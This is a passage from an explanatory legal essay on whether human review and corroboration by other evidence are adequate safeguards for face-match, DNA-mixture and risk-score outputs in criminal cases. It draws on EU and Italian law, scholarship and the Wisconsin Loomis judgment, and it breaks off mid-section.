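# Human intervention and corroboration as safeguards for AI tools in criminal justice

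## What do machine outputs do in a criminal case, and what is a judge's autonomy?

Police forces and courts in many countries use software to identify suspects, interpret forensic traces and estimate how likely a person is to offend again. A machine output is a result of such software used in a criminal case, such as a face match, a statistic about a DNA sample or a risk score. Machine outputs can be wrong, and the people who receive them often cannot see how the software produced them. The usual safeguard is that a human must review the output and other evidence must support it.

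Both parts have a footing in law and scholarship. European Union law generally forbids decisions that harm a person and rest solely on automated processing, as Lelieur (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administration of Criminal Justice*, explains, and where states make exceptions they must at least give the person a right to human intervention. Ubertis (2024), in *Perizia, prova scientifica e intelligenza artificiale nel processo penale*, a study of expert evidence in Italian criminal trials, adopts the view that an AI output is a mere clue, which always needs corroboration, meaning support from other evidence. Put together, the safeguard is an argument:

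- No court decides on the machine output alone.
- A person with the authority, competence, information and time to reject the output has actually assessed it.
- Evidence other than the output supports it.
- Therefore the judge's assessment of the evidence remains the judge's own.

Each step of the argument needs testing. A ban on relying solely on an output still allows the output to supply nearly all of the judge's reasons. A reviewer who has the power to reject results may never use it. Supporting evidence may share the output's error, as when a witness picks out a man after seeing the photograph that the software returned. The conclusion is about how the judge reasoned, but the premises cover only procedure and the contents of the case file. A court could therefore satisfy every premise even if the judge simply adopted the output.

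### Three kinds of output

Suppose a shop camera records a thief whom nobody recognises. An officer submits a still image to a face search. The software converts the face into measurements, compares them with those of stored photographs, scores each photograph for similarity and returns a ranked list of lookalikes. It can return a list even if the thief's photograph is not in the database. According to Lelieur's comparative study, which draws on about twenty national reports, the Dutch police system CATCH searches a database of current and past suspects and convicted people. A trained expert reviews the candidates, and if the expert sees a match, two more experts assess it independently.

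In Finland the police may use their face search to direct an investigation but not to produce evidence, and the German position is similar. The output is then an investigative lead, which police officers see first. A judge may see it in a warrant application, much later, or not at all if the file records the arrest but not the search that led to it. One of the 32 resolutions agreed by a group of criminal law professors and printed in Lelieur's volume would require the file to document any use of AI. A face match read as an identification is a claim about a past fact, such as that a particular man was in a shop, but the software supports only the claim that two images resemble each other to some degree.

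DNA-mixture software is used at a later stage. When several people have touched a knife handle, the traces they leave may be too poor for an analyst to separate by traditional methods. A laboratory can run the data through a program such as STRmix, which forensic laboratories have used in Ontario since 2016 and in Quebec since 2018. The analyst first chooses two hypotheses, for instance that the suspect and two unknown people left the DNA, or that three unknown people did. The program then calculates how probable the observed data would be under each hypothesis and divides one probability by the other. An expert presents this ratio as evidence at trial, where the judge or jury hears it and the defence may challenge it. The ratio measures the strength of a trace, not when or how the DNA reached the knife. Both hypotheses may also be false, since the program compares only the two that the analyst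 chose.

Judges use risk scores to decide what to do with a person, not to decide what that person did. Suppose a 23-year-old man comes before a bail judge on a theft charge. The tool weights recorded facts such as his age, the pending charge and his criminal history, adds them up and places him in a risk category. Two well-known American tools are COMPAS, which a private company sells, and the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in their research review in *Man and Machine* that most such tools appear to rest on older statistical formulas instead of machine learning, despite the frequent talk of AI. Depending on the tool and the place, judges see the scores at bail and sentencing, and parole boards see them when considering release.

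A risk score estimates the probability that a defendant will miss court, be rearrested, or be convicted of a new crime. How much of a judge's decision the score covers depends on what else the judge may consider. Some bail judges may by law consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so a score covers almost the whole question. Sentencing judges ordinarily weigh retribution and deterrence as well. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a COMPAS score at sentencing on condition that it was not the determinative factor.

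The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess the risk an individual poses, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or help judicial authorities interpret facts and law. It sets requirements for these systems, including human oversight, but does not settle what weight a court may give to their outputs. Gless (2026) notes in *European Approaches to AI-Generated Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* that the European frameworks do not specifically regulate the use of AI as evidence, which remains a matter for national law.

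### What the numbers mean

A false positive is a result that wrongly flags someone, such as when the top match in a face search is a man who was at home asleep during the crime. How often this happens depends partly on the threshold, the score above which people treat a result as a match or a person as high risk. Lowering the threshold catches more of the right people but also flags more of the wrong ones, and raising it does the reverse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative because it involves deciding whether it is worse to flag the wrong person or miss the right one. A judge who reads only the words "high risk" may therefore be accepting a value judgement that a vendor or an agency made years earlier.

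The base rate is how common something is in a group. If 50 of every 1,000 people released on bail reoffend, the base rate is 5 per cent, and a tool that never predicted reoffending would be right 95 per cent of the time but useless. A low base rate also raises the proportion of false alarms among the people a tool flags as likely to reoffend. If a tool flags 40 of the 50 future reoffenders and one in five of the other 950 people, or 190, then only 40 of the 230 people flagged, about 17 per cent, will reoffend. A judge who is told only that the tool catches 80 per cent of reoffenders could easily think that a flagged person is almost certain to reoffend.

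A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false: a ratio of 10,000 means that the DNA data are 10,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if he did not. It does not mean that he is 10,000 times more likely to have contributed than not. To get from one to the other, a fact-finder needs the odds on the other evidence, and multiplies:

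odds after the DNA evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If the contributor could be any one of a million people, and nothing else points to the suspect, the odds before the test are about 1 to a million. The software's ratio of 10,000 raises those odds to about 1 to 100, a probability of roughly 1 per cent. If other evidence has already narrowed the field to 100 equally likely people, the same ratio gives a probability of about 99 per cent. The results differ because the other evidence differs, and weighing that evidence is the fact-finder's task.

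Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation while neglecting other information. For example, a detective sees the name at the top of the list and does not check whether the man was abroad that week. Ubertis describes a related "automation fallacy", which is unreflective trust in technology merely because it is technology. Several of the national reports in Lelieur's study attribute automation bias to the fact that statistical results seem scientific. Studies of how risk scores influence judges have so far found modest effects.

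### Autonomy, independence and accuracy

Judicial autonomy is a judge's capacity to reach and justify a finding by assessing the evidence herself rather than deferring to another source. Legal writers often discuss it as independence. Lelieur treats overreliance on software as a threat to the right to an independent judge under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and describes the worry that a judge may freely give up part of her independence. In its institutional sense, however, independence means freedom from pressure by the government, the parties or others with a stake in the outcome. Satterthwaite (2025), the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, also conflates the two ideas in her report *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*. According to the International Association of Judges' *AI in judicial systems*, a short notice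 of that report, she regards access to a human judge as essential to judicial independence.

A judge can have independence without autonomy, or autonomy without independence. A judge with secure tenure may copy a risk category into an order without thinking about it, while one whom a minister can dismiss may still work through the evidence in a burglary trial for himself. The two overlap to some extent in practice. If a ministry or company designs the tool and sets its threshold, a judge who defers to the output gives that ministry or company some control over the decision.

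Autonomy is also different from accuracy. A judge who studies the camera footage for an hour and weighs it against the alibi acts autonomously even if she convicts the wrong man. She can also reach the right result by deferring to a sound likelihood ratio that she does not understand. Lelieur's study cites the American scholar Aziz Huq, who prefers a right to a well-calibrated machine decision over a right to a human one, partly because machines can classify and predict with fewer errors. If a correct result were the only aim of a trial, that argument would be strong wherever the software performed better. Defenders of judicial autonomy reply that a convicted person is owed reasons, which he can contest and a higher court can review. Ubertis bases this point on the Italian constitution, which requires judges to give reasons for their decisions and subjects them only to the law. He argues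 that a binding prediction would make the duty to give reasons meaningless, but a hypothetical forecast that the judge remains free to reject would not.

A judge can rely on expert help and still be autonomous. Judges routinely depend on doctors, accountants and fingerprint examiners, and no judge could master every science that comes into a courtroom. Ubertis, borrowing a phrase from the Italian scholar Oreste Dominioni, says the judge needs a "culture of criteria", meaning enough grasp of method to examine whether a technique is valid and whether the expert applied it properly. On this view, a judge relies on a DNA program autonomously if she can explain why it deserves the weight she gives it and what would have led her to give it less, but she defers to it if her only reason is that the program produced the figure.

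The Dutch contributors to Lelieur's study propose distinguishing software that assists a decision from software that steers it, though Lelieur doubts that the distinction is easy to draw in practice. In the cases where risk tools assist with bail, sentencing or early release, a judge always takes the final decision, but the judge's signature on the order doesn't show how far the tool steered the decision. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *Human–Robot Interactions and Procedural Law*, ask whether the judge will remain the actual decision-maker or become a figurehead for the system.

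### Free evaluation and the fear of legal proof

In most of the countries that Lelieur compares, courts may admit any kind of evidence that the law does not forbid, and judges evaluate it freely. Free evaluation means that the judge weighs the evidence by reason, without weights fixed by law. In most systems, the judge must explain the result in writing.

The principle replaced an older one, legal proof, under which the law fixed how much each kind of evidence counted. Ambos (2023), in *«Intime conviction» in Germany*, describes two versions. Positive rules defined what amounted to proof and could oblige a judge to decide against his own conviction. One example is the requirement of two witnesses in the Carolina, the criminal code of the Holy Roman Empire. Negative rules required both the judge's conviction and the prescribed evidence, such as a confession. Revolutionary France broke with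 the system in 1791, when it instructed its new juries to decide by their own conviction, and Prussia followed for most cases in 1846. Judges under the old rules already had some discretion, so the break was not complete.

Many lawyers long saw legal proof as the only effective protection against arbitrary judges. The Prussian jurist Savigny argued against it in a memorandum before the reform, because he thought persuasion about a fact depends on too many circumstances of the individual case for general rules to cover. Free evaluation still required judges to follow logic and common experience, and was never meant to let them decide on a hunch. Ambos concludes that a judge's conviction must rest on reasons that the judge can communicate to others.

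Some scholars fear that decisive machine outputs would bring legal proof back. A statute or a line of cases could do this openly by declaring that a likelihood ratio above some figure proves identity, or courts could come to treat the figure as conclusive out of habit. Habit would in one respect be worse than the old system, because the old rules were law that lawyers could read and dispute, whereas the weights inside a commercial program may be a trade secret. Ubertis thinks the danger recedes if an output is accepted only when the judge agrees with it. However, he does not rule out requiring a judge who rejects an output to give fuller reasons than one who accepts it. This duty would leave the judge free to reject the output, but would make doing so more work than accepting it.

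A rule that a machine output can never suffice without other evidence is a negative rule of proof of the old type, because it binds judges even when the output has fully convinced them. Lawyers who support both free evaluation of evidence and compulsory corroboration therefore have to justify an exception to free evaluation.

All this applies to systems in which professional judges find the facts and explain their findings. In jury systems the jury finds the facts, usually without giving reasons, although, as Ambos observes, it may still have reasoned carefully. Judges in these systems still have to assess machine outputs themselves when making other decisions. They decide whether a face match, together with any other evidence, justifies a warrant. They also decide whether the jury may hear a DNA program's ratio. In Canada, for example, a party that offers expert testimony based on new science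 must first satisfy the judge that the science is reliable. At bail, and in most jury systems at sentencing, a risk score goes directly to the judge.

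## When does human intervention count as meaningful?

A judge who receives a face match with a warrant application, or a risk score at bail, may have full power to reject it and still accept it without examining it. Lawyers looking for a standard that rules this out found one in the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Article 36, a British disarmament group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into that debate in 2013, when states at the United Nations were struggling to define an autonomous weapon. Ubertis, citing the Italian philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, recounts that states could require meaningful human control over the attacks of every weapon system without first agreeing on a definition.

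Ubertis (2020), in *Intelligenza artificiale, giustizia penale, controllo umano significativo*, applied the idea to criminal procedure, and he restated it in his 2024 study of expert evidence. One of his reasons is that nobody can reconstruct the state of a neural network at a given moment, so complete control over how it reached a result is impossible.

The idea changed when it moved from warfare to criminal trials. A commander controls an attack before it happens, but a judge usually receives a finished result and can only decide what to do with it. The person affected also has a right to contest the result at trial, which the target of an attack does not have. Ubertis mainly wants to keep that contest fair, so several of his requirements are about what the parties can see and dispute.

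### Five requirements for the courtroom

Under Ubertis's proposal, a court could use an AI output only if:

1. the way the system works is public, and specialists have examined it by the standards of peer review;
2. its potential error rate is known;
3. an explanation translates the algorithm's technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that the judge, the parties and their lawyers can follow it;
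4. the parties can debate which data the system stores, how it groups them and which correlations it draws, especially where these bear on the case;
5. the judge justifies accepting the result in the light of what emerged at trial, and evaluates the facts freely and with reasons.

The first two requirements come from *Daubert*, a 1993 decision in which the United States Supreme Court listed factors for admitting scientific testimony. The factors also include whether anyone has tested the technique, or could test it, and whether specialists generally accept it. Italy's Court of Cassation has adopted these factors and added that judges should check the expert's competence and independence. Ubertis quotes a reading of *Daubert* under which the error rate must be known and not too high, but he requires only that it be known. A face-search program that often errs could therefore meet his requirement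 if someone has measured its error rate. The judge would have to decide whether that rate is tolerable when justifying the result under the fifth requirement.

The third requirement has a precedent in a 2020 ruling by the Italian Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, on software that assigned teachers to schools. That software applied legal rules about who should get which post, so someone could translate its formula back into those rules. The weights in a risk score reflect which facts went together with reoffending in past data. An expert can tell the judge that being young adds points, and can show the data, but cannot translate the points into a legal rule, because they don't apply one. The fourth requirement is more useful for such tools. The defence could argue, for instance, that the data came from another region, or that they count arrests and so partly measure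 where the police patrol.

Ubertis does not think it reasonable to impose these conditions during preliminary investigations, when investigators might use a system to suggest explanations for a suspect's behaviour, find places where there may be traces or form hypotheses about a cause of death. But he says investigators may never use a tool that violates fundamental rights, such as a personality profile that undermines the right not to incriminate oneself. He adds that the court may not use an output at trial if it does not meet the five requirements.

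The exemption is wide. If a face search gives the police a name and they then find other evidence, the prosecution may never offer the match at trial, and the five requirements would never apply to it. In Italy, judges also decide on pre-trial custody during the preliminary investigation, so the exemption, read literally, would cover an output that helped to detain a suspect for months.

At trial, Ubertis relies on expert evidence to make the requirements workable. An Italian judge can appoint an expert, and the prosecution and defence can name their own consultants. Lawyers examine them under much the same rules as witnesses. He insists on this procedure even when the judge knows the science, because a judge who relied on private knowledge would leave the parties without clear questions and answers to respond to, and they cannot cross-examine the judge. With several experts examining a system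 from different perspectives, the court could check that the first three requirements hold and give the parties the debate that the fourth requires. The judge would then have the material needed to justify the result. The experts might also run different systems on the same question, and if the results diverged, the judge might decide to use none of them.

### Can people review what machines produce?

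In *Difendersi dall'intelligenza artificiale o difendersi con l'intelligenza artificiale?* (2022), an essay on defending oneself against AI and with it, the Italian criminal procedure scholar Giulia Lasagni argues that people have a limited ability to review automated results, probably too limited to give the affected person an effective remedy.

Lasagni starts with medicine, where doctors tend to accept or reject an AI system's diagnosis outright and seldom work through its merits. Time pressure makes this worse. She cites a 2014 estimate that European border guards have on average about twelve seconds per person to decide on entry. The estimate describes guards checking travellers and their documents, not reviewing AI outputs, but she expects similar constraints when officials review hits from the EU's automated screening of travellers.

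She sees the same danger in overloaded criminal courts. A judge with many cases could be tempted to treat an assessment of dangerousness the way the doctors treat a diagnosis. Unless the error is obvious, checking the result properly may take more work than deciding without the tool. That undermines the usual reason for buying such tools, which is to save time.

Even a judge with enough time may lack the material for a review. Lasagni points to a French dispute over the software that allocated university places, in which access to the source code did not reveal how the system had reached its results. A reviewer also needs the data, because a score compares one person with a chosen reference group, and nobody can dispute the comparison without knowing who is in the group. Private companies often hold these data, sometimes in another country, and disclosure could expose the people in the reference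 group, who have nothing to do with the case. Lasagni adds that Italian courts already struggle with ordinary digital evidence, which is simpler. She concludes that human intervention after the event mainly identifies someone to hold responsible, which has some value but is far less than a remedy.

Ubertis replies that the objection assumes a judge working alone, whereas in a real trial the parties contribute, and their experts can find weaknesses that the judge would miss. He also finds Lasagni's phrase "automated decision" ambiguous, because it seems to mean the machine's result in one place and the judge's ruling adopting that result in another. If it means the ruling, human control would matter only on appeal. He notes that Lasagni's own proposal is close to expert evidence. She would have a second, independently developed system assess the same question, and she prefers that the judge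 weigh the two results like the opinions of competing experts.

The reply meets the objection about competence, because experts can explain what a judge cannot work out alone. It does less about the missing data, because a company may still refuse to give them to a court-appointed expert. It also makes the shortage of time worse, since expert proceedings take weeks and a bail hearing may last minutes. Lasagni recognises that they are also expensive and suggests that public institutions pay for verification tools, for example at the courts of appeal, because many defence lawyers could not afford them. Ubertis's model therefore suits a contested DNA ratio in a murder trial much better than a risk score in a bail hearing.

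### What the law requires

European data-protection law sets a lower standard than Ubertis does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, applies when police, prosecutors and criminal courts process data to deal with crime. Its Article 11 bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Where a state makes an exception, the person has a right to human intervention.

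Human involvement therefore matters at two points. If a person takes part in the decision, the prohibition does not apply. If nobody does and the law permits the automated decision, the affected person can ask for human intervention afterwards. Neither article specifies how much the human must do.

The EU's national data-protection regulators filled part of this gap in their joint guidelines of October 2017 on the GDPR, from which Lasagni quotes. They advised that a decision is not solely automated if a human reviews it and takes account of other factors. They warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement", and said that oversight needs someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision". Under these guidelines, which do not bind courts, neither a signature alone nor review by a clerk who could never alter the result is enough.

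In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in legal protection, because the bank could say a person had made the decision but could not explain the score, and the agency, which could explain it, would say it had made no decision.

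The ruling shifts attention from whether a human took the final step to how much that human relied on the score. If it applied to bail, it would matter most where the law lets the judge consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. But the case concerned credit and the GDPR. The directive also uses the words "based solely on automated processing", which supports the same reading but does not settle it. The Court also did not say how strong that reliance must be. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse credit, and few judges follow a tool that closely.

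The AI Act is more detailed. Article 14, as reproduced with the July 2026 amendments on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Because the article only requires that people be able to do these things, a system can comply even if its overseer approves every output.

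Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But it leaves them free to organise their own resources. A police force could appoint a trained officer with full authority to reject alerts and then send that officer more alerts than anyone could examine. It is debatable whether "necessary support" includes enough time.

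The act comes closest to requiring an actual assessment in its rule on remote biometric identification, which includes searching for an unknown person's face in a database. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Dutch procedure for CATCH, with its two further experts, appears to satisfy this already. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, where a mistake can put someone in prison, or in migration, border control or asylum.

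Other duties apply even when the two-person check does not. If the police search recorded footage for someone's face, they may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output. To search for a person already suspected or convicted of an offence, they need authorisation from a court or a comparable authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. The act exempts a search from authorisation if it is used to first identify a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. The search for the unknown shop thief would probably be exempt, so no judge would have to approve it. The police must still document each use in the relevant police file, which would help a judge find out later that a search took place. The system must also log who verified the result. Two names in the log prove that two people confirmed the match, but not that they compared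 the faces carefully. Users of the system must keep the logs for at least six months, so the logs may already be deleted when a trial starts.

*Recital 61* of the act says that AI may support judges' decision-making power or independence but should not replace it, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". It does not specify what a judge has to do for a decision to be human-driven, and, as a recital, it guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own. Purely administrative tools, such as those that remove names from judgments, are not high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that finds similar cases and then drafts text for the decision from their outcomes. The Commission classes the whole tool as high-risk because the combined outputs may materially influence the result.

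Most of this does not apply yet. The bans in Article 5 already apply, but the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that the Omnibus also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. Until December 2027, a European defendant who claims that nobody really reviewed a face match has to rely on data-protection law and national procedure. The data-protection rules may change too. The Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending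 the AI Act*.

In Italy, Article 15 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, reserves for the judge every decision on how to interpret and apply the law, how to evaluate facts and evidence, and what orders to make. This rules out a verdict by software. However, the article does not specify how the judge must treat a tool's output, so a judge who adopts a score in one line has still formally made the decision.

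Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and this definition extends to decisions by police and other law-enforcement bodies. The act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. Ministers may also make regulations describing cases that do or do not qualify. If informing the person would obstruct an investigation, the police can dispense with some of the usual safeguards, but a human must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The act became law in June 2025 and left ministers to set the dates on which these provisions take effect.

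### Six conditions, and three people who might meet them

Taken together, these sources support six conditions for meaningful human intervention:

- Authority: the person may reject the output and will not suffer for doing so.
- Competence: the person understands what the output measures and how it can go wrong.
- Information: the person can see what went into the output, how often such outputs are wrong, and the other evidence in the case.
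- Time: the person has long enough to use that information.
- Actual assessment: the person examines this output in this case.
- Reasons: the person records why the output deserved acceptance or rejection, so that others can dispute it.

Authority and competence have the firmest legal basis, in the regulators' guidelines and Article 26. Information appears in most of Ubertis's requirements. The AI Act partly covers it by requiring providers to state a system's accuracy and known risks in the instructions for use, but these go to the organisation that uses the system, and the defence may never see them. None of the provisions expressly mentions time, although Lasagni's objection shows that the other conditions achieve little without it. The duty to give reasons falls mainly on judges. A police officer can give reasons in a short note, but without one nobody can later establish whether the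 officer made an assessment.

Suppose an officer receives 60 face-match alerts in a two-hour session and signs every one. He has the authority to reject them and has completed the training. The signatures alone do not prove that he failed to look, because a careful reviewer would also sign 60 correct alerts. Whether his record is suspicious depends on the error rate. If one alert in ten is wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that all 60 were correct is 0.9^60, or about 0.2 per cent. The officer has almost certainly approved at least one false match, either because he did not examine the alerts or because he could not tell which were false. If only one alert in a thousand is wrong, the probability is about 94 per cent, and signing all 60 is little evidence of carelessness. His supervisor therefore needs to know the error rate to judge the officer as well as the software.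 The officer probably also lacks time, with only two minutes per alert. If he signed without looking, the decision would count as solely automated under the regulators' guidelines.

Suppose the bail judge may depart from the risk score of the 23-year-old accused of theft but cannot find out what went into it. She reads the file, listens to his lawyer and weighs the score against both. This is enough under the guidelines, since she reviews the output, considers other factors and can change the result. But she still cannot weigh the score properly. If it already includes his age and the pending charge, and she treats them as further grounds for concern, she counts both twice. She also has no way of noticing if the tool has mistakenly used another man's criminal record.

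She would be intervening meaningfully if she rejected the score because nobody will tell her what it contains, which is a good reason to reject it. But she cannot meaningfully accept it, because she has no basis for deciding how much weight it deserves. Ubertis would exclude such a score at trial, since neither the judge nor the parties could examine how it was produced. The legal tests do not distinguish between accepting and rejecting an output, and they would let her rely on it.

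Finally, suppose a judge in a trial without a jury hears that a program calculated a likelihood ratio of 10,000 linking the defendant to the DNA on a knife. Experts for both sides explain how the program works and how it performed in tests. She asks what the ratio would be if the defendant's brother had handled the knife instead, and finds that evidence in the file rules the brother out. She then accepts the figure and explains why. She meets all six conditions, even though she, like the officer, accepted the program's result. Agreeing with a tool therefore does not by itself show deference, and counting how often people override a tool cannot show whether they review its results.

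Her reasons distinguish her from a judge who merely copied the figure, and an appeal court will look for the difference there. This counts against a duty to give fuller reasons for rejecting an output than for accepting it, which Ubertis leaves open. Under such a duty, a judge who agreed after a full review could write as little as one who had not reviewed the output, and the appeal court would have trouble telling them apart. Ubertis's fifth requirement avoids this problem because it obliges the judge to justify accepting the output.

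## What does a rule of corroboration require?

The judge who accepted the DNA ratio reviewed it fully. Even if the file had contained no other evidence against the defendant, free evaluation would have allowed her to convict him. Under a rule of corroboration, she could not have convicted him on the ratio alone, however carefully she had examined it.

Courts and legislators made rules of corroboration for human witnesses long before they dealt with software. An accomplice who testifies for the prosecution may be hoping for a lighter sentence, and because he knows how the crime happened, he can falsely implicate an innocent man in an otherwise accurate account. English judges therefore had to warn juries about convicting on an accomplice's word alone. In *R v Baskerville* (1916), the Court of Criminal Appeal held that corroboration meant independent evidence connecting the accused with the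 crime. Under that test, a broken window that matches the accomplice's account is not enough, because the accomplice would know about the window whether or not the accused was involved.

People sometimes confess to crimes that never happened, so the common law required other evidence that somebody had committed the crime. In its traditional form, this rule does not require other evidence that the person who confessed was the culprit, whereas the accomplice rule does require support on who committed the crime. Each rule requires support on the point where that kind of evidence is most likely to mislead. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), an article on how courts should test machines as sources of evidence, Roth suggests that similar requirements could apply to some machine outputs.

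### Clues and accomplices in Italian law

Article 192 of the Italian Code of Criminal Procedure lets the judge evaluate evidence freely but requires the judge to state the results and the criteria used. It limits this freedom for two kinds of evidence. A court may not infer a fact from clues unless they are serious, precise and concordant, and it must assess a co-accused's statement together with other evidence that confirms its reliability.

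A clue is a known fact from which the court infers an unknown one. For example, a court might infer that a man took part in a burglary from the facts that his car was outside the shop at midnight and that he sold one of the stolen watches the next day. Each clue is serious if it strongly supports that inference, and precise if it does not fit an innocent explanation equally well. The clues are concordant if they support the same conclusion. All three tests concern the inference from the known facts to the unknown one.

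The accomplice rule requires the court to examine the source as well. In its *Marino* judgment of 1992, Italy's Court of Cassation told judges to consider first the accomplice's credibility, including his motives and his relations with the accused, then whether his statement is consistent and detailed, and finally whether outside evidence confirms it. Later judgments require the outside evidence to concern the accused's own part in the crime. Another accomplice's statement can serve as this evidence, but only if the two accomplices did not agree on their story or learn it from each other.

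If a face match counted as a clue, a court could add it to the car and the watch and convict without knowing how often the software returns the wrong man. Under the accomplice rule, the court would also have to establish how the program performs on images of that quality. The accomplice rule suits machine outputs better, because the main danger is in how the program produced the result. The analogy is imperfect, though. If an accomplice is right about ten details the police can check, the court has some reason to believe him on the eleventh. A face search usually produces a single claim about the culprit, so evidence of its reliability has to come from tests on other cases.

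Ubertis adopts the view of Mitja Gialuz, an Italian scholar of criminal procedure, that an AI output is a mere clue and always needs other evidence. Gialuz derives this from the ban on decisions based solely on automated processing, including Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. In his view, meaningful human involvement is not enough to satisfy the ban, because even a human's decision may not rest exclusively on the output. He argues that the directive requires human intervention even where it allows exceptions, so the ordinary rule must require something more. This inference is open to doubt, because under an exception the human may step in only after the machine has decided. The directive's wording could reflect that difference in timing rather than a duty to find other evidence.

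Gialuz's formula also combines parts of both Italian rules. He calls the output a clue, but requires other evidence to confirm it, as the accomplice rule does. The formula does not by itself oblige anyone to examine the source. Ubertis's five requirements for the courtroom add that obligation, so the two proposals together come close to treating the output like an accomplice's statement.

### A risk score in Wisconsin

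Gialuz was writing about risk scores, and the best-known judgment on those is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

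The report prepared for the sentencing hearing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated Loomis's pretrial risk, risk of general reoffending and risk of violent reoffending on a scale of one to ten. He scored high on all three. The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the results of the risk tools, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

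Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds. He argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information but could not check the score, because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept its method secret. He also argued that a score drawn from group data denied him an individualised sentence, and that the tool improperly took gender into account. An expert for the defence testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

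The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. It noted that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. He could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the number of his arrests, and argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. He could therefore contest the inputs, but not the weight the tool gave them. The court accepted that a sentence might not be individualised if the score were the determinative factor, but thought a score was useful alongside other factors. It held that using gender made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on gender in choosing the sentence.

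The court then limited how judges may use the scores. A score may be one relevant factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, in assessing whether the community can safely accommodate an offender under supervision, and in setting the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determinative factor in the decision about supervision. They must also explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". Any report that contains a score must warn the judge that:

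- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
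- Northpointe designed it for the prison and probation authorities, not for sentencing.

The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. If a judge concludes, partly from the score, that an offender would be unsafe under supervision in the community, the usual alternative is prison, so the score has influenced the decision whether to imprison him.

The demand for independent support is also ambiguous. When Loomis challenged his sentence, the trial judge said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The higher court accepted this, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have contested the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. The score was therefore used to corroborate the judge's findings, whereas the usual safeguard requires other evidence to corroborate the score. The other factors were enough to justify the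 sentence, but nobody had shown that they confirmed the score. Loomis's criminal history could hardly confirm it, because COMPAS had used that history to calculate it. Nobody could test the judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that a court may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, meaning that the sentence may not depend on it. Justice Abrahamson would have required judges to evaluate the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would bring the judgment closer to the Italian accomplice rule. She thought the court had understood COMPAS poorly. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet they had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

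### A second machine or a margin of error

The Wisconsin judgment leaves the choice of supporting factors to the judge, but one of Roth's proposals would specifically require a second opinion from another machine, because outsiders struggle to validate the statistics that complex proprietary programs produce. She notes that such a rule would have ended the Hillary prosecution before trial, since the DNA programs gave conflicting results on whether the defendant was a likely contributor.

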